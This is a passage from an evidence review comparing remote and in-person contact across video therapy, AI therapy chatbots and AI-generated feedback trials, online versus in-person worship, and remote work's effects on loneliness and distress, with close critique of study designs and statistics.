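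The review by Fernandez and colleagues also shows how much the result depends on what video therapy is compared with. Video therapy had an advantage of 0.77 SD over a waiting list but none over meeting in person. (They describe the advantage over waiting lists as significant, although the interval they report, −0.05 to 1.60, includes zero.) Patients' scores improved by 1.34 SD during video CBT and by only 0.66 SD during other video therapies. This difference doesn't establish that CBT is better suited to video, because the before-and-after changes include whatever recovery would have happened anyway and don't show how the same therapies would have done in person.

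On the evidence so far, adults with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress who would accept either format get about the same symptom relief from CBT by video as in person. The finding is limited to people who would accept either format because those with a strong preference seldom agree to be assigned at random. As Zandieh and colleagues point out, the trials also enrolled mainly middle-aged people in high-income countries and followed them for a median of about six months. The trials provide much less evidence about an 85-year-old who dislikes computers, or someone whose only private room is the bathroom.

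### The bond between patient and therapist

Therapists have long worried that a screen would weaken the therapeutic alliance, which is the working bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and methods of treatment. Researchers measure it with short questionnaires.

On average, patients rate the alliance, their working relationship with the therapist, about the same by video as in person. *Therapeutic alliance in videoconferencing psychotherapy compared to psychotherapy in person* (2023), a meta-analysis of 18 publications, found a difference of −0.09 SD in patients' ratings (interval −0.26 to 0.07) and 0.04 SD in therapists' ratings. Being apart seems to do little harm to this relationship, at least as patients and therapists describe it. Similarly, in the Spanish diaries analysed by Elmer and colleagues, young people felt just as valued in digital conversations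 as face to face.

The alliance may also matter less at a distance. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) combined 34 samples, with 4,862 patients treated by video or telephone, and found a correlation of 0.15 between the alliance and how well treatment went. Squaring the correlation shows that about 2% of the variation in outcome goes along with variation in the alliance. The link was somewhat weaker than in studies of in-person therapy. The reviewers suggest that the therapist may have less influence on the outcome in teletherapy, or that other processes may have more.

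The bond may contribute even less than the 2%. The correlation was larger when researchers measured the alliance late in treatment, when patients who are getting better have good reason to think well of their therapist. A warm rating of the bond is therefore weak evidence that a treatment works, whether patients are rating a therapist or software.

### Less therapist, similar results

In 29 of the 54 trials that Zandieh and colleagues reviewed, the remote patients worked through CBT modules on their own instead of having live sessions. A therapist answered questions and checked homework, typically for 10 to 30 minutes per module. These trials are included in the same near-zero average. Zandieh and colleagues did not test whether remote CBT works less well with a little therapist time than with a lot, and they call for research on that question. But if a live hour with a therapist were the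 main reason CBT works, removing it in more than half of the trials should have produced a visible gap.

Some online programmes remove the therapist completely. The usual view is that guided programmes work somewhat better than unguided ones, largely because people without guidance give up. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026), a commentary on AI in health care, cites work in which dropout from digital programmes without human guidance reached 96%. A programme that nearly everyone abandons can still appear effective if only the people who finish are counted.

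Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested several levels of human involvement in one trial by randomly assigning 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course. Four of these also received written feedback about once a week, two from a human therapist and two from an OpenAI model. In each pair, the researchers told one group that a human had written the feedback and the other that an AI had. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth stayed on a waiting list.

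On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, participants started at about 40. Those on the waiting list were still at 40 after nine weeks. Across the five groups that took the course, final scores were 13.6 points lower than on the waiting list, a very large effect of 1.23 SD. Feedback made no detectable difference. Participants who received it finished at about 26 points, and those who worked alone at about 24.

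Scores also differed little between AI and human feedback. They were 1.15 points worse with AI feedback, with an interval from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Before the trial, the researchers had set 3.3 points worse as the largest difference they would accept. The interval extended past that limit, so they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good. They had hoped to recruit 480 people but stopped early. Ratings of the alliance did not differ significantly between human and AI feedback, although before treatment 74% of people had found the idea of human feedback more credible.

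This trial does not show that AI can replace a therapist. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent, though he or she changed none of them. A more basic problem is that human feedback had no measurable benefit over no feedback, so an AI that matches it has not been shown to help either. Only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire, compared with 96 of the 176 who received feedback, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit of having someone read their homework.

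### Therapy chatbots

A therapy chatbot handles the conversation as well as the feedback. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly more among Therabot users. According to the university's own account, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025), users trusted Therabot and communicated with it about as well as people do with a mental health professional.

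No patient in the trial saw a professional, though, so that comparison has to rely on people in other studies. The waiting list is also a weak comparison. In the Swedish trial, people who read modules on their own, without any conversation, finished about 15 points better than people on the waiting list. Better results than a waiting list therefore cannot show that talking with the chatbot caused the improvement. The cause might have been the content of the therapy, the daily prompts, or just having started something.

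Trials with stronger comparators are less flattering to chatbots:

- Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 young adults in China to a chatbot, to trained undergraduate counsellors or to no treatment. Neither treatment significantly beat no treatment in the main analysis.
- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with questionnaires alone in 185 adults. Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms, so the benefit did not depend on the specialised design.
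- *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of studies of university students, found that chatbots did better than inactive controls but had no reliable advantage over other conversational programs.

In the Chinese trial, all the participants in treatment believed they were talking to an AI, including those who were in fact typing to a student. Those with a human still rated the treatment as more beneficial than those with the chatbot did, and in interviews they described more flexible and more emotionally supportive conversations. Prejudice against machines cannot explain the difference, because both groups thought they were talking to one. However, the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models, and a newer model might well close the gap.

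Pooled results for AI therapy suggest a modest benefit for depression and little or none for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.40 SD in depression across ten studies and 0.03 SD in anxiety across eight. A second meta-analysis, of 20 generative AI trials, found a smaller improvement in depression, 0.21 SD, which was no longer significant under a stricter statistical method, according to Yesil Science's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026). The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to have a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. A chatbot trial in pregnant women and new mothers found no benefit for either condition, as Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

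Chatbots may help some people who would otherwise get no treatment, and many people with depression get none. But video therapy has matched in-person therapy in head-to-head trials that together included thousands of patients. None of these chatbot trials compared a chatbot with a qualified therapist in live conversation, so the success of video therapy is not evidence that chatbots work as well, even though both are used through a screen.

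### From symptoms to belonging

In the trials that Meyer-Keirath and colleagues reviewed, a course of therapy took about sixteen and a half hours on average. Patient and therapist met by appointment to work on an agreed problem, then stopped. The therapist learned a great deal about the patient, who learned little about the therapist and only had to attend and do the homework. When therapy succeeds, the patient no longer needs to come, but a choir would not last if its members left as soon as they felt better.

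Neither in-person nor video therapy provides a surrounding group, so these trials can't show what people lose when they watch a livestream instead of attending their parish.

The outcomes also differ. A patient whose nightmares stop may still have nobody to collect them from hospital. Symptom scores for post-traumatic stress or panic hardly measure loneliness. Researchers have tested companion chatbots on loneliness itself, which is closer to the question.

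Some of the benefit of remote CBT may come from seeing other people in person. The Swedish course instructed participants to do exposure exercises, in which they deliberately faced the social situations they feared, with colleagues, shopkeepers and acquaintances. If that contact helped them, the online programme complements in-person social life, and its good results depend on participants having people to meet.

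Group therapy, used in 19 of the 54 trials in the review by Zandieh and colleagues, is the closest these trials come to testing a community. The difference between remote and in-person CBT was similar in group and individual treatment. But a therapy group usually consists of strangers who share a diagnosis, the median course in the review lasted ten sessions, and the researchers measured symptoms. A trial of belonging would need other measures, such as whether members still saw one another a year later and whether anyone called when a member stopped coming.

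## Is online worship as good for people as attending in person?

Unlike a course of therapy, a congregation brings people together for years, and its members get to know one another's families. When services moved to screens in 2020, members kept the sermons and prayers but lost the building and most of one another's company. This makes worship the closest available test of whether screens can replace physical community. The test is messy because most people watched or attended by choice or necessity, not by random assignment.

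### Does attending in person improve health?

For decades, researchers have associated churchgoing with good health. Christianity Today (2021) reports that among US medical workers, frequent attenders were 29% less likely to become depressed than people who never attended, and about a fifth as likely to die by suicide. Weekly attenders were 33% less likely to die during 16 years of follow-up. *COPE*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between mental health services and congregations, summarises a systematic review of thousands of studies of religion and health. In the few hundred best studies, communal practices such as attending services had the most consistent links with better health. *The Relationships Between Religious Service Attendance, Spirituality, Loneliness, and Social Isolation* (Taylor and Nguyen, 2024) found that older Americans who never attended were lonelier and more isolated than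 those who went at least once a year.

But, as with the invented lunch club, people who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to attend. Okruszek, Piejka and Żurek (2022), in *Take Me to (the Empty) Church*, surveyed 564 young Polish adults and found that frequent attenders were less lonely, and that their larger social networks statistically accounted for the difference. The result held even when the researchers left out everyone respondents knew through worship, so part of the explanation may be that people with plenty of friends elsewhere are also more likely to go to church.

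Studies that follow the same people for years can deal with some of this. PsyPost's *Religious attendance may not boost mental health, long-term study finds* describes Gabriele Prati's study of whether people's mental health changed when their own attendance changed. Petrova (2026), in *Does going to religious services actually improve your mental health*, reports an analysis of long-term data in which weekly attendance neither prevented common mental illnesses nor raised wellbeing. Major-Smith, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional causality between religion and mental health*, found little conclusive evidence that British parents' religiosity affected their later depression and anxiety, or the reverse.

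These doubts affect the comparison with online worship, because if attending in person has little effect on depression, online worship could have no effect and still match it. Belonging, loneliness and practical help are more informative outcomes, since a congregation can most plausibly affect those.

### An experiment with 43 churchgoers

In *The power of presence*, Van Cappellen, Nelson and McClear (2025) asked 43 adult Christians to attend one service in person and one online, in random order. The volunteers wore Fitbits and filled in a questionnaire straight after each service. Since everyone tried both formats, differences between people who choose to watch online and people who choose to attend in person cannot explain the results.

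After the online service, participants reported weaker transcendent experiences and emotions, such as feeling changed by the service, than they did after attending in person. They also reported less shared identity with the congregation and felt less close to God. According to Duke University's *Online religious services may be less effective than in person*, their hearts averaged 79 beats a minute online and 84 in person, and they burned 127 calories online and 161 in person. Their wellbeing scores were similar.

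The extra five heartbeats a minute may not mean that people were more moved, since standing up for hymns raises anyone's pulse. The weaker sense of shared identity is more important because it bears directly on belonging.

The similar wellbeing scores do not show that the two formats are equally good. With 43 people attending both services, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, assuming that a person's scores after the two services correlate at about 0.5. Even a month of friendly phone calls had at best a slightly larger effect than that on housebound Texans' loneliness, and a single church service is unlikely to change general wellbeing by nearly as much. On the same assumption, the researchers would have needed about 200 people for an 80% chance of showing that online worship is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse.

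The experiment was also very short. Someone who watches one service at home still has the friends they made in person, and any loss of belonging might take a year to appear. Van Cappellen concludes only that virtual worship "doesn't replicate exactly the in-person experience".

### Why the pandemic surveys disagree

Surveys from the pandemic cover far more people, over longer periods, and their results conflict. Upenieks, Hill and colleagues (2023) report the results least favourable to online worship in *"Electronic Church" 2.0*, which uses a national sample of 1,717 Americans. In-person attendance was associated with better mental and physical health, while virtual attendance was unrelated to either once the researchers had adjusted for other differences between people. Religion Watch's *New research shows digital religion's down- and upsides during pandemic* (2023) dates the survey to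 2021 and reports the researchers' explanation that people who attend in person get social support and the emotional energy that Collins attributes to shared rituals.

Illness could produce the same pattern even if both formats helped people equally. In 2021, people with a weak heart or a strong fear of infection had good reason to watch from home, while healthier and more confident members went back. If watching helped those at home, their worse starting point could hide the benefit and make it look like no effect. Adjustment removes this bias only to the extent that the survey measured the relevant illnesses and fears.

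The pandemic also changed in-person worship. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on communal religious worshippers' mental health* describes the British restrictions of 2020, which included masks, distancing and a ban on congregational singing. Where such rules applied, researchers were comparing livestreams with restricted services, so their results may understate the advantage of attending an ordinary service.

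Shiba, Cowden and colleagues (2023), in *Associations of online religious participation during COVID-19 lockdown with subsequent health*, followed 8,951 British adults through the first lockdown. Places of worship were closed, so they compared online participation with no participation. They examined 21 outcomes in August 2020, about three months after the strict lockdown ended, and adjusted for earlier church attendance, personality and, when available, each outcome's level in March.

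Most of the 21 outcomes, including depression and anxiety, showed little association with online worship. There were three apparent benefits:

- People who took part less than weekly were more satisfied with life, by 0.25 SD.
- They were also happier, again by 0.25 SD.
- People who took part at least weekly had about a quarter of the odds of reporting thoughts of self-harm.

With 21 outcomes, about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if online worship did nothing. Shiba and colleagues therefore required a probability below 0.0024, which is 0.05 divided by 21. Life satisfaction passes easily. They report that happiness passes too, but the intervals they print for happiness and self-harm imply probabilities of roughly 0.004, slightly too high to pass. The researchers also had no March data on happiness or self-harm, so they could not adjust for where people started. Prior faith might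 well account for the self-harm result, since many weekly viewers belonged to religions that forbid suicide and had presumably held those beliefs long before they watched services online.

Weekly participants were also slightly lonelier than people who took no part, by 0.14 SD, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction and may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may reflect the loss of in-person services rather than an effect of livestreams. Before the pandemic, 69% of the weekly participants had attended in person every week, so they had lost more company than people who never went to church. Online services may have made up for some of that loss and still left them lonelier than people who took no part.

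Oddly, occasional participation was associated with greater life satisfaction, but weekly participation was not. Occasional participants had begun lockdown as the least satisfied and the loneliest, so they had more room to recover.

The most favourable result for online worship comes from Svob, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Pre- and Post-Pandemic Religiosity and Mental Health Outcomes*. In their American sample, people who attended online had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. The researchers asked about online attendance and symptoms in the same survey, so we cannot tell which came first, although they call the study prospective and had measurements from before the pandemic. Severe depression probably also keeps people from attending online, which could help explain the result.

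Only 30 of the 187 people in that analysis had attended online at all. Two of the eight outcomes were statistically significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple tests, and a second depression questionnaire showed no significant difference. Attending in person during the pandemic was also associated with lower depression, though this association was slightly smaller and not significant. The study therefore gives no reason to think that online worship was better than attending in person.

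Support from other people may be a more direct measure of what a congregation provides. Mosavel, Hoadley and colleagues (2022), in *Religiosity and COVID-19*, surveyed 461 worshippers in New York, Miami and San Francisco in the first months of the pandemic. Compared with people who did not use remote worship, those who had started using it had 1.77 times the odds of saying that practical help from neighbours had become harder to get. Those who had used it before 2020 and continued had 2.62 times the odds of feeling that others now took less interest in them. However, an overall support score showed no significant difference, and the researchers did not adjust for age, income or health, though the groups differed on all three. People who were losing support may also have turned to online worship to find it.

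Results are more encouraging where worshippers can respond to one another. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, reports that online religious engagement had its largest positive effect on social wellbeing, which includes feelings of belonging, citing group chats, discussions and shared digital rituals. Religion Watch describes surveys in the United States and Israel in which smartphone use by itself had no relation to wellbeing, but Americans who used their phones to reach services, or to pray and study with fellow believers, had higher wellbeing. Their phone use may not be the cause, since they chose how to use their phones, and keen believers with many religious friends would get more messages from them.

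None of the surveys comes close to showing that online worship is equivalent to attending in person. The Duke experiment gives fairly good evidence that, for people who can do either, attending in person produces a stronger sense of belonging on the day. It is still unclear whether a year of watching online leaves the same people lonelier or more depressed than a year of attending.

### What viewers do, and whom they feel close to

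Pew Research Center's *Online Religious Services Appeal to Many Americans* reports on a survey from November 2022, when 33% of US adults regularly attended services in person, 27% regularly watched them online or on television, and 17% did both. Among regular attenders, 65% felt strongly connected to the other people in the room. Among regular viewers, only 28% felt strongly connected to the people attending the service they watched, and 22% to other viewers.

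The screen may not be responsible for all of this large gap. Only 26% of viewers watched only the congregation they attended in person, and 36% had no in-person congregation. A woman in Ohio who watches a famous preacher in Texas and has never met anyone in the pews would be unlikely to feel close to them. About half of viewers watched alone, and a quarter said they felt like active participants.

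People who both attended in person and watched online can better compare the two, and 76% of them preferred attending, while 11% preferred watching. Viewers were nearly as satisfied as attenders with the sermons (68% and 74%), but less satisfied with the music (54% and 69%). This is roughly what Collins would expect, since people only need to hear a sermon, but hymns are better when sung with others.

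Faith Communities Today's *This Place Means Everything to Me* (2025) presents a survey of 24,165 American churchgoers by the Hartford Institute for Religion Research, which studies congregations. About a quarter regularly took part online, most of them as well as attending in person. The survey asked what they did during an online service:

| Activity during an online service | Share of online participants |
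|---|---|
| Pray or meditate | 95% |
| Read along | 79% |
| Sing along | 71% |
| Do other things at the same time | 64% |
| Comment or engage with other participants | 51% |
| Take part in rituals | 38% |
| Volunteer as part of the service | 31% |

One participant in the institute's earlier case studies admitted to attending worship online while shopping at Costco. But most people who did other things during the service also prayed or sang, and 87% of online participants were satisfied.

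Satisfaction is a poor measure of belonging, though. Online participants gave less money, volunteered less, attended less often and had fewer close friends in the congregation than people who came in person. We cannot tell from this whether watching online weakens commitment, because someone with no friends at a church has less reason to drive there, and a new parent may temporarily have no time for friends or volunteering.

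The sample probably makes churches in general look better than they are. Just over half of the responses came through 764 congregations that sent the questionnaire to their members, and the rest came from commercial panels. Most respondents belonged to large churches. People who had left religion altogether because online worship bored them would have been unlikely to answer.

### People who cannot attend

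Only 8% of online participants in the Hartford survey watched because they preferred it. The most common reason was convenience, at 46%, but about three in ten cited illness, accessibility, caregiving or being homebound. In Pew's survey, about a third of viewers said that a disability or illness was at least a minor reason for watching.

A housebound woman who can't attend in person needs to know whether watching a service is better than not watching one, and the 65% figure for attenders who feel connected doesn't answer that. Shiba and colleagues made the closest comparison, and found a few possible benefits and no reliable harm. But most of their participants could go out again by the summer, so the study is weak evidence about somebody who will be at home for the rest of her life.

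An ordinary livestream gives her nobody to talk to, so she might get more from a service on Zoom or from regular phone calls like those in the Texas trial. A congregation could also easily make the mistake of no longer visiting her because she now "comes" online, and the stream would then replace the visits without her having any say.

### Rites that require presence

Some traditions hold that parts of worship cannot happen at a distance. *Religious worship online*, a qualitative study of two virtual Sunday services, found that participants thought they could not celebrate the Eucharist online because they could not consume the bread and wine the priest had blessed. It also found that people who tried both services generally preferred the evening one, which had no Eucharist. Better video or sound would evidently not have solved the problem. Orthodox Jews face a similar difficulty, since their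 law requires ten men to be together for certain prayers and they do not operate screens on the Sabbath.

Catholic and Orthodox Christians in the Hartford survey were much more likely than Protestants to attend in person, which the institute attributes to the central place of the Eucharist. When they did watch online, they were more likely to cite worries about infection and less likely to cite convenience. Yet Svob and colleagues found less depression among online attenders in a sample that was more than 80% Catholic. Watching a Mass online may make people feel better even if they believe they have not taken part in it.

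### Have livestreams emptied the pews?

If online worship were a good enough substitute for most people, we might expect many of them to have stayed at home after 2020, and some did. *How the COVID-19 pandemic affected U.S. religious life* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports that in October 2024, 13% of US adults said they attended in person less often than before the pandemic, and 7% said more often. For watching services, 13% said more often and 6% said less. The share taking part in some way stayed at about 40% throughout. Online worship seems to have displaced a modest amount of in-person attendance, though people who had drifted away for other reasons may have kept watching to avoid leaving entirely.

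Other people watch services online in addition to attending in person. Hartford's respondents who did both were more likely than online-only participants to be young, to have children and to have increased their attendance over five years. The institute suggests that they now watch on Sundays when they would once have missed church. If so, the livestream supplements their attendance, and comparing it with a service in person would understate its value to them.

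In late 2025 the institute surveyed 7,453 congregations. Religion News Service's *Worship attendance at churches up for the first time in decades* (2026) reports that median in-person attendance was 70, up from 65 in 2020 and a pandemic low of 45. In 2000 it was 137. But in 2025, slightly more congregations were still shrinking by at least 5% than growing by that much.

Median attendance can rise without more people going to church. Suppose five churches have 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 worshippers, so the median is 60. If the smallest closes and its members stop going to church, the median of the other four is 70, although 20 fewer people attend. *Congregational recalibration*, from In Trust, notes that much of the reported growth seems to come from people moving between churches. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that livestreams have caused a general collapse in attendance.

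Volunteering has also recovered to about its pre-pandemic level, with 40% of congregants giving time regularly. Donating has moved online more easily than volunteering, because some volunteer work, such as cooking a funeral lunch, has to be done in person. Around 40% of congregations' revenue now comes through online giving, though much of it may come from people using their phones in the building.

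### Could a better livestream help?

Van Cappellen has proposed adding a chat function to online services so that worshippers can greet each other, and extra camera angles to show the people in the pews as well as whoever is leading. The chat would let worshippers reply to each other. The extra camera angles should help most when viewers already know the congregation, and may not help at all when they live a thousand miles away.

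Pew's survey gives some indirect support for encouraging viewers to take part. Those who sang, knelt or prayed aloud at home felt more connected to other worshippers, as did those who watched with someone else. Members of historically Black Protestant churches were the most likely to join in like this, and 42% of them felt strongly connected to the people in the building, compared with 22% to 25% in the other Christian groups. But people who already feel part of a congregation are presumably more willing to sing at home, so getting a reluctant viewer to sing might do very little to make them feel connected.

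Half of the Hartford survey's online participants already commented or otherwise engaged with others during services, so researchers could test a chat function fairly cheaply by switching it on for some viewers and off for others. Van Cappellen's team is now running a larger project with evangelical and Black Protestant Christians, due to finish in August 2027. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Worship 2.0* lists one large quasi-experiment and two field experiments, which will also examine how the set-up of an online service affects its benefits. The team expects virtual worship to benefit people more than no worship but less than attending in person.

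## Has remote work made people lonelier?

People who watch church services at home have mostly chosen to, but employees had far less say when offices closed in 2020. Whether they worked from home depended largely on whether they could do their job on a laptop, and many never went back to the office full time. According to *Another pandemic repercussion*, a report from the University of Minnesota health news service CIDRAP, the share of US workers working remotely rose from roughly 7% in 2019 to 28% in 2023. They still had meetings and messages, but they no longer shared a building with their colleagues or commuted among strangers.

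### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Home Alone* (Baktash, 2026) followed German employees over time and found that those who switched to working from home became lonelier. Simply comparing home workers with other employees can give the wrong answer. In the same study, home workers were less lonely than other employees, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for income, occupation and other characteristics.

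Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Imagine that accountants, who can work at home, average 10 points on a distress questionnaire in 2019, and nurses, who can't, average 11. By 2023 the accountants are at 13 and the nurses at 12. If we compared only the 2023 scores, we would estimate that home working adds 1 point. If we looked only at the accountants' change, we would estimate 3 points, but that includes the effects of inflation, politics and everything else that upset people in those years. The nurses lived through the same events and rose by 1 point, so we subtract 1 from 3 and estimate that home working adds 2 points.

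The subtraction is valid only if the accountants' score would also have risen by 1 point without home working, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups' scores moved together before 2020, but they can't observe what would have happened to accountants if the offices had stayed open. If pay rose faster for nurses after 2020, for example, that might have kept nurses in better spirits, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to home working.

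### More time alone in the United States

*Home alone* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) applied this method to five national surveys of 588,322 American workers from 2011 to 2024, excluding 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic itself kept people apart. It compared "remotable" jobs, such as software engineering and marketing, with jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing. Pallais explains in Simon's *Working from home works against mental health* that comparing occupations also addresses the possibility that depressed people ask to work from home. By 2024, people in remotable jobs worked fully remotely on 31% of workdays, compared with 9% for other workers, according to Psychiatric News' *As Remote Work Rises, Mental Health Declines*.

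Relative to other workers, people in remotable jobs spent about one more waking hour alone per workday than before the pandemic. Their chance of spending a whole day alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. They also socialised with friends after work less than before. Harrington suggests that going for a drink is easier for office workers because they all finish at about the same time and in the same part of town.

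Some of the figures sound more dramatic than they are. An NPR report on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH said the chance of going a whole day with no human contact, not even a wave to a barista, rose by 72%. CIDRAP gives the same result as a rise of 1.0 percentage point. Together, these figures imply that such days rose from about 1.4 in every 100 (1.0 ÷ 0.72) to about 2.4. The relative increase is large because such days were already rare.

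But the increases were much larger among people who lived alone than among those who lived with family. The share of days with no human contact rose by 3.9 percentage points for those living alone and 0.3 for those living with family. The share of days spent entirely alone rose by 7.0 and 0.7 points. CIDRAP describes people living alone as ten times "more likely" to spend a day alone, but ten is the ratio of the two increases, not of the two risks. Harrington told Scientific American (*Remote work is making Americans lonelier and sadder, new study suggests*) that in recent years about a quarter of respondents who lived alone and had jobs that could be done remotely had spent the entire day alone.

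None of these findings directly measures loneliness. The time-use survey records who was physically with the respondent, so someone who spends eight hours on video calls counts as alone. The researchers measured social isolation, distress and mental health care, but did not ask whether people felt lonely.

### How much of the distress comes from remote work?

Distress rose by 0.1 standard deviations among people whose jobs can be done remotely, relative to people in other jobs, on a questionnaire about six feelings, including hopelessness, nervousness and worthlessness. An increase of that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile of distress to about the 54th. Among people living alone, distress severe enough to interfere with daily life was about 15% more common in jobs that can be done remotely than in other jobs, and the share with prescriptions for depression or anxiety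 rose by 5.1 percentage points more.

The 0.1 SD is an average over everyone in a remotable job, including people who still went in every day. In their *New York Times* essay *We liked remote work. Then we looked at the data*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) write that people in these jobs worked from home three times as often in 2024 as in 2019. Their share of remote workdays therefore rose from about 10% to 31%. In other jobs the share reached only 9%, so it rose by at most 9 points. The gap between the groups must have widened by 12 to 21 points.

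If remote work caused the whole change, dividing the change by that gap gives a rough estimate of the effect of going from never working at home to always doing so. For time alone, the estimate is about five to eight extra hours a day, which is believable because it is roughly the length of a working day. For distress, it is about 0.5 to 0.8 SD. That is at least as large as the effect of a month of friendly phone calls on the loneliness of housebound Texans, and it seems too large for an arrangement that most workers say they like. The estimate may be inflated because remote work also hurts colleagues who still come in to a half-empty office, or because something else got worse in remotable jobs after 2020.

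Whole days without company can't be the only cause of the rise in distress, because distress also rose among people who lived with family, who had hardly any more such days. Compared with them, people who lived alone had ten times the rise in whole days alone but only about twice the rise in distress, according to the paper's results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is work from home bad for your mental health?* (2026). Missing colleagues during working hours might account for the rest, and so might causes unrelated to company.

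Emanuel and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. If remote workers were just freer to see a doctor, they should also have had more appointments and prescriptions for physical problems, and they didn't. This check is incomplete for therapy, which works by video, unlike a physical examination, but easier access to therapy probably wouldn't raise scores on a distress questionnaire. Emanuel and Harrington also argue that fear of losing work to AI can't explain a rise that began in 2020.

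By one estimate, remote work accounts for about a third of the increase in Americans' distress since 2011. That figure depends on attributing the entire difference between remote and non-remote jobs to remote work, so it is probably an upper estimate.

### Why did the effect fade in Britain?

*Loneliness, Mental Health and the Work-From-Home Revolution* (Cowan and Spearing, 2026) used the same method on British data and reached a different conclusion. People whose 2019 jobs suited remote work became lonelier and more distressed during the pandemic, relative to other workers. By 2023 both differences had disappeared, although they still worked from home much more than the others.

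| | Emanuel and colleagues | Cowan and Spearing | Baktash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
| Home-working group | People in remotable jobs when surveyed | People in remotable jobs in 2019 | People who began working from home because of the pandemic |
| Same people followed? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Main outcomes | Time alone, distress, mental health care | Loneliness, mental health symptoms | Loneliness |
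| Years after the change | 2022 to 2024 | Pandemic years to 2023 | 2021 |
| Result | Lasting rise in time alone and distress | Rise that had gone by 2023 | Rise in loneliness |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. A British accountant might spend more time alone but have stopped minding by 2023. But both teams also measured mental health and got conflicting results.

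Timing is not a promising explanation either. If workers needed a few years to adjust, distress in the American data should have been falling by 2023 and 2024, but Emanuel and Harrington write that it "has not abated".

A more plausible explanation is that people changed jobs. Suppose that after 2020 some anxious nurses retrain as software testers to work at home. Most of the American surveys question new people each year, so they would show average distress rising in jobs that can be done remotely and falling in nursing, even though nobody had become more anxious. Cowan and Spearing avoid this problem by grouping everyone by their 2019 job. Researchers can test the explanation by doing the same with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the only one of the five American surveys that follows the same people for many years.

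Researchers can also split the British sample by household. The American effect was largest among people living alone, so if Britons living alone had also recovered by 2023, the two countries really would differ. The American effect is small (0.1 SD), so the British result contradicts it only if the British confidence interval excludes an effect of that size. It is much harder to test whether some unrelated trend, such as falling morale among British nurses, made the remote workers look better by comparison.

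Other British evidence ties the harm to lockdown. *Home working and social and mental wellbeing*, an analysis of seven long-running UK surveys, linked home working to loneliness and distress in the winter of 2020 to 2021, when restrictions had returned, but not in the preceding months, when people could go out. Working at home may be much easier to bear when people can socialise outside work.

Baktash's German results don't show whether the effect lasts, because they end in 2021, still a pandemic year, when Cowan and Spearing also found more loneliness. Baktash measured loneliness on a 0–12 scale in 2013, 2017 and 2021. People who had started working from home because of the pandemic became lonelier relative to those who hadn't, by 0.40 points, or about 0.17 SD. Loneliness in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel between 2013 and 2017, which supports the method. Baktash cites an Australian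 study by Sundermeyer in which working from home increased loneliness only in the long run, the opposite of the British pattern, but that study didn't account for who chooses to work at home.

There is good evidence that remote workers became lonelier during the pandemic, but little evidence that they are lonelier now. It is unresolved whether they are still more distressed.

### Who is affected, and does hybrid work help?

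In Germany, the increase in loneliness was concentrated among people with less company at home. Loneliness rose by about half a point among unmarried employees and those without children, but did not change significantly among married employees or parents. It also rose by 0.45 points among extroverts, while the estimated fall of 0.21 points among introverts was not statistically significant.

Only people who had gone fully remote showed a statistically significant rise in loneliness. The estimate for people working partly from home was smaller and not significant, which is encouraging for hybrid work but doesn't prove that it is harmless. The American study couldn't separate hybrid workers from fully remote ones, so it provides no evidence about hybrid work alone.

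Two randomised trials have tested hybrid schedules. In one, *Is Hybrid Work the Best of Both Worlds?*, Choudhury, Khanna and colleagues (2024) randomly varied how many days employees of an organisation in Bangladesh came to the office. Those who came in about two days a week felt less isolated from their colleagues than those who came in more or less often. Duarte, in a summary for the Harvard Kennedy School, identifies the organisation as the aid organisation BRAC and reports that the trial covered 148 employees over nine weeks.

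People who came in more often felt more isolated, which is odd, because more office days should have helped if being in the same place were all that mattered. The hybrid workers also sent more emails, to a wider range of people, according to an earlier version of the paper (Choudhury, Khanna and colleagues, 2022). They may have felt less isolated because combining office days with messages kept them in touch with more of the organisation, in which case email complemented meeting in person. But with so few employees, the result could also be partly luck, and nine weeks is too short to learn whether friendships fade.

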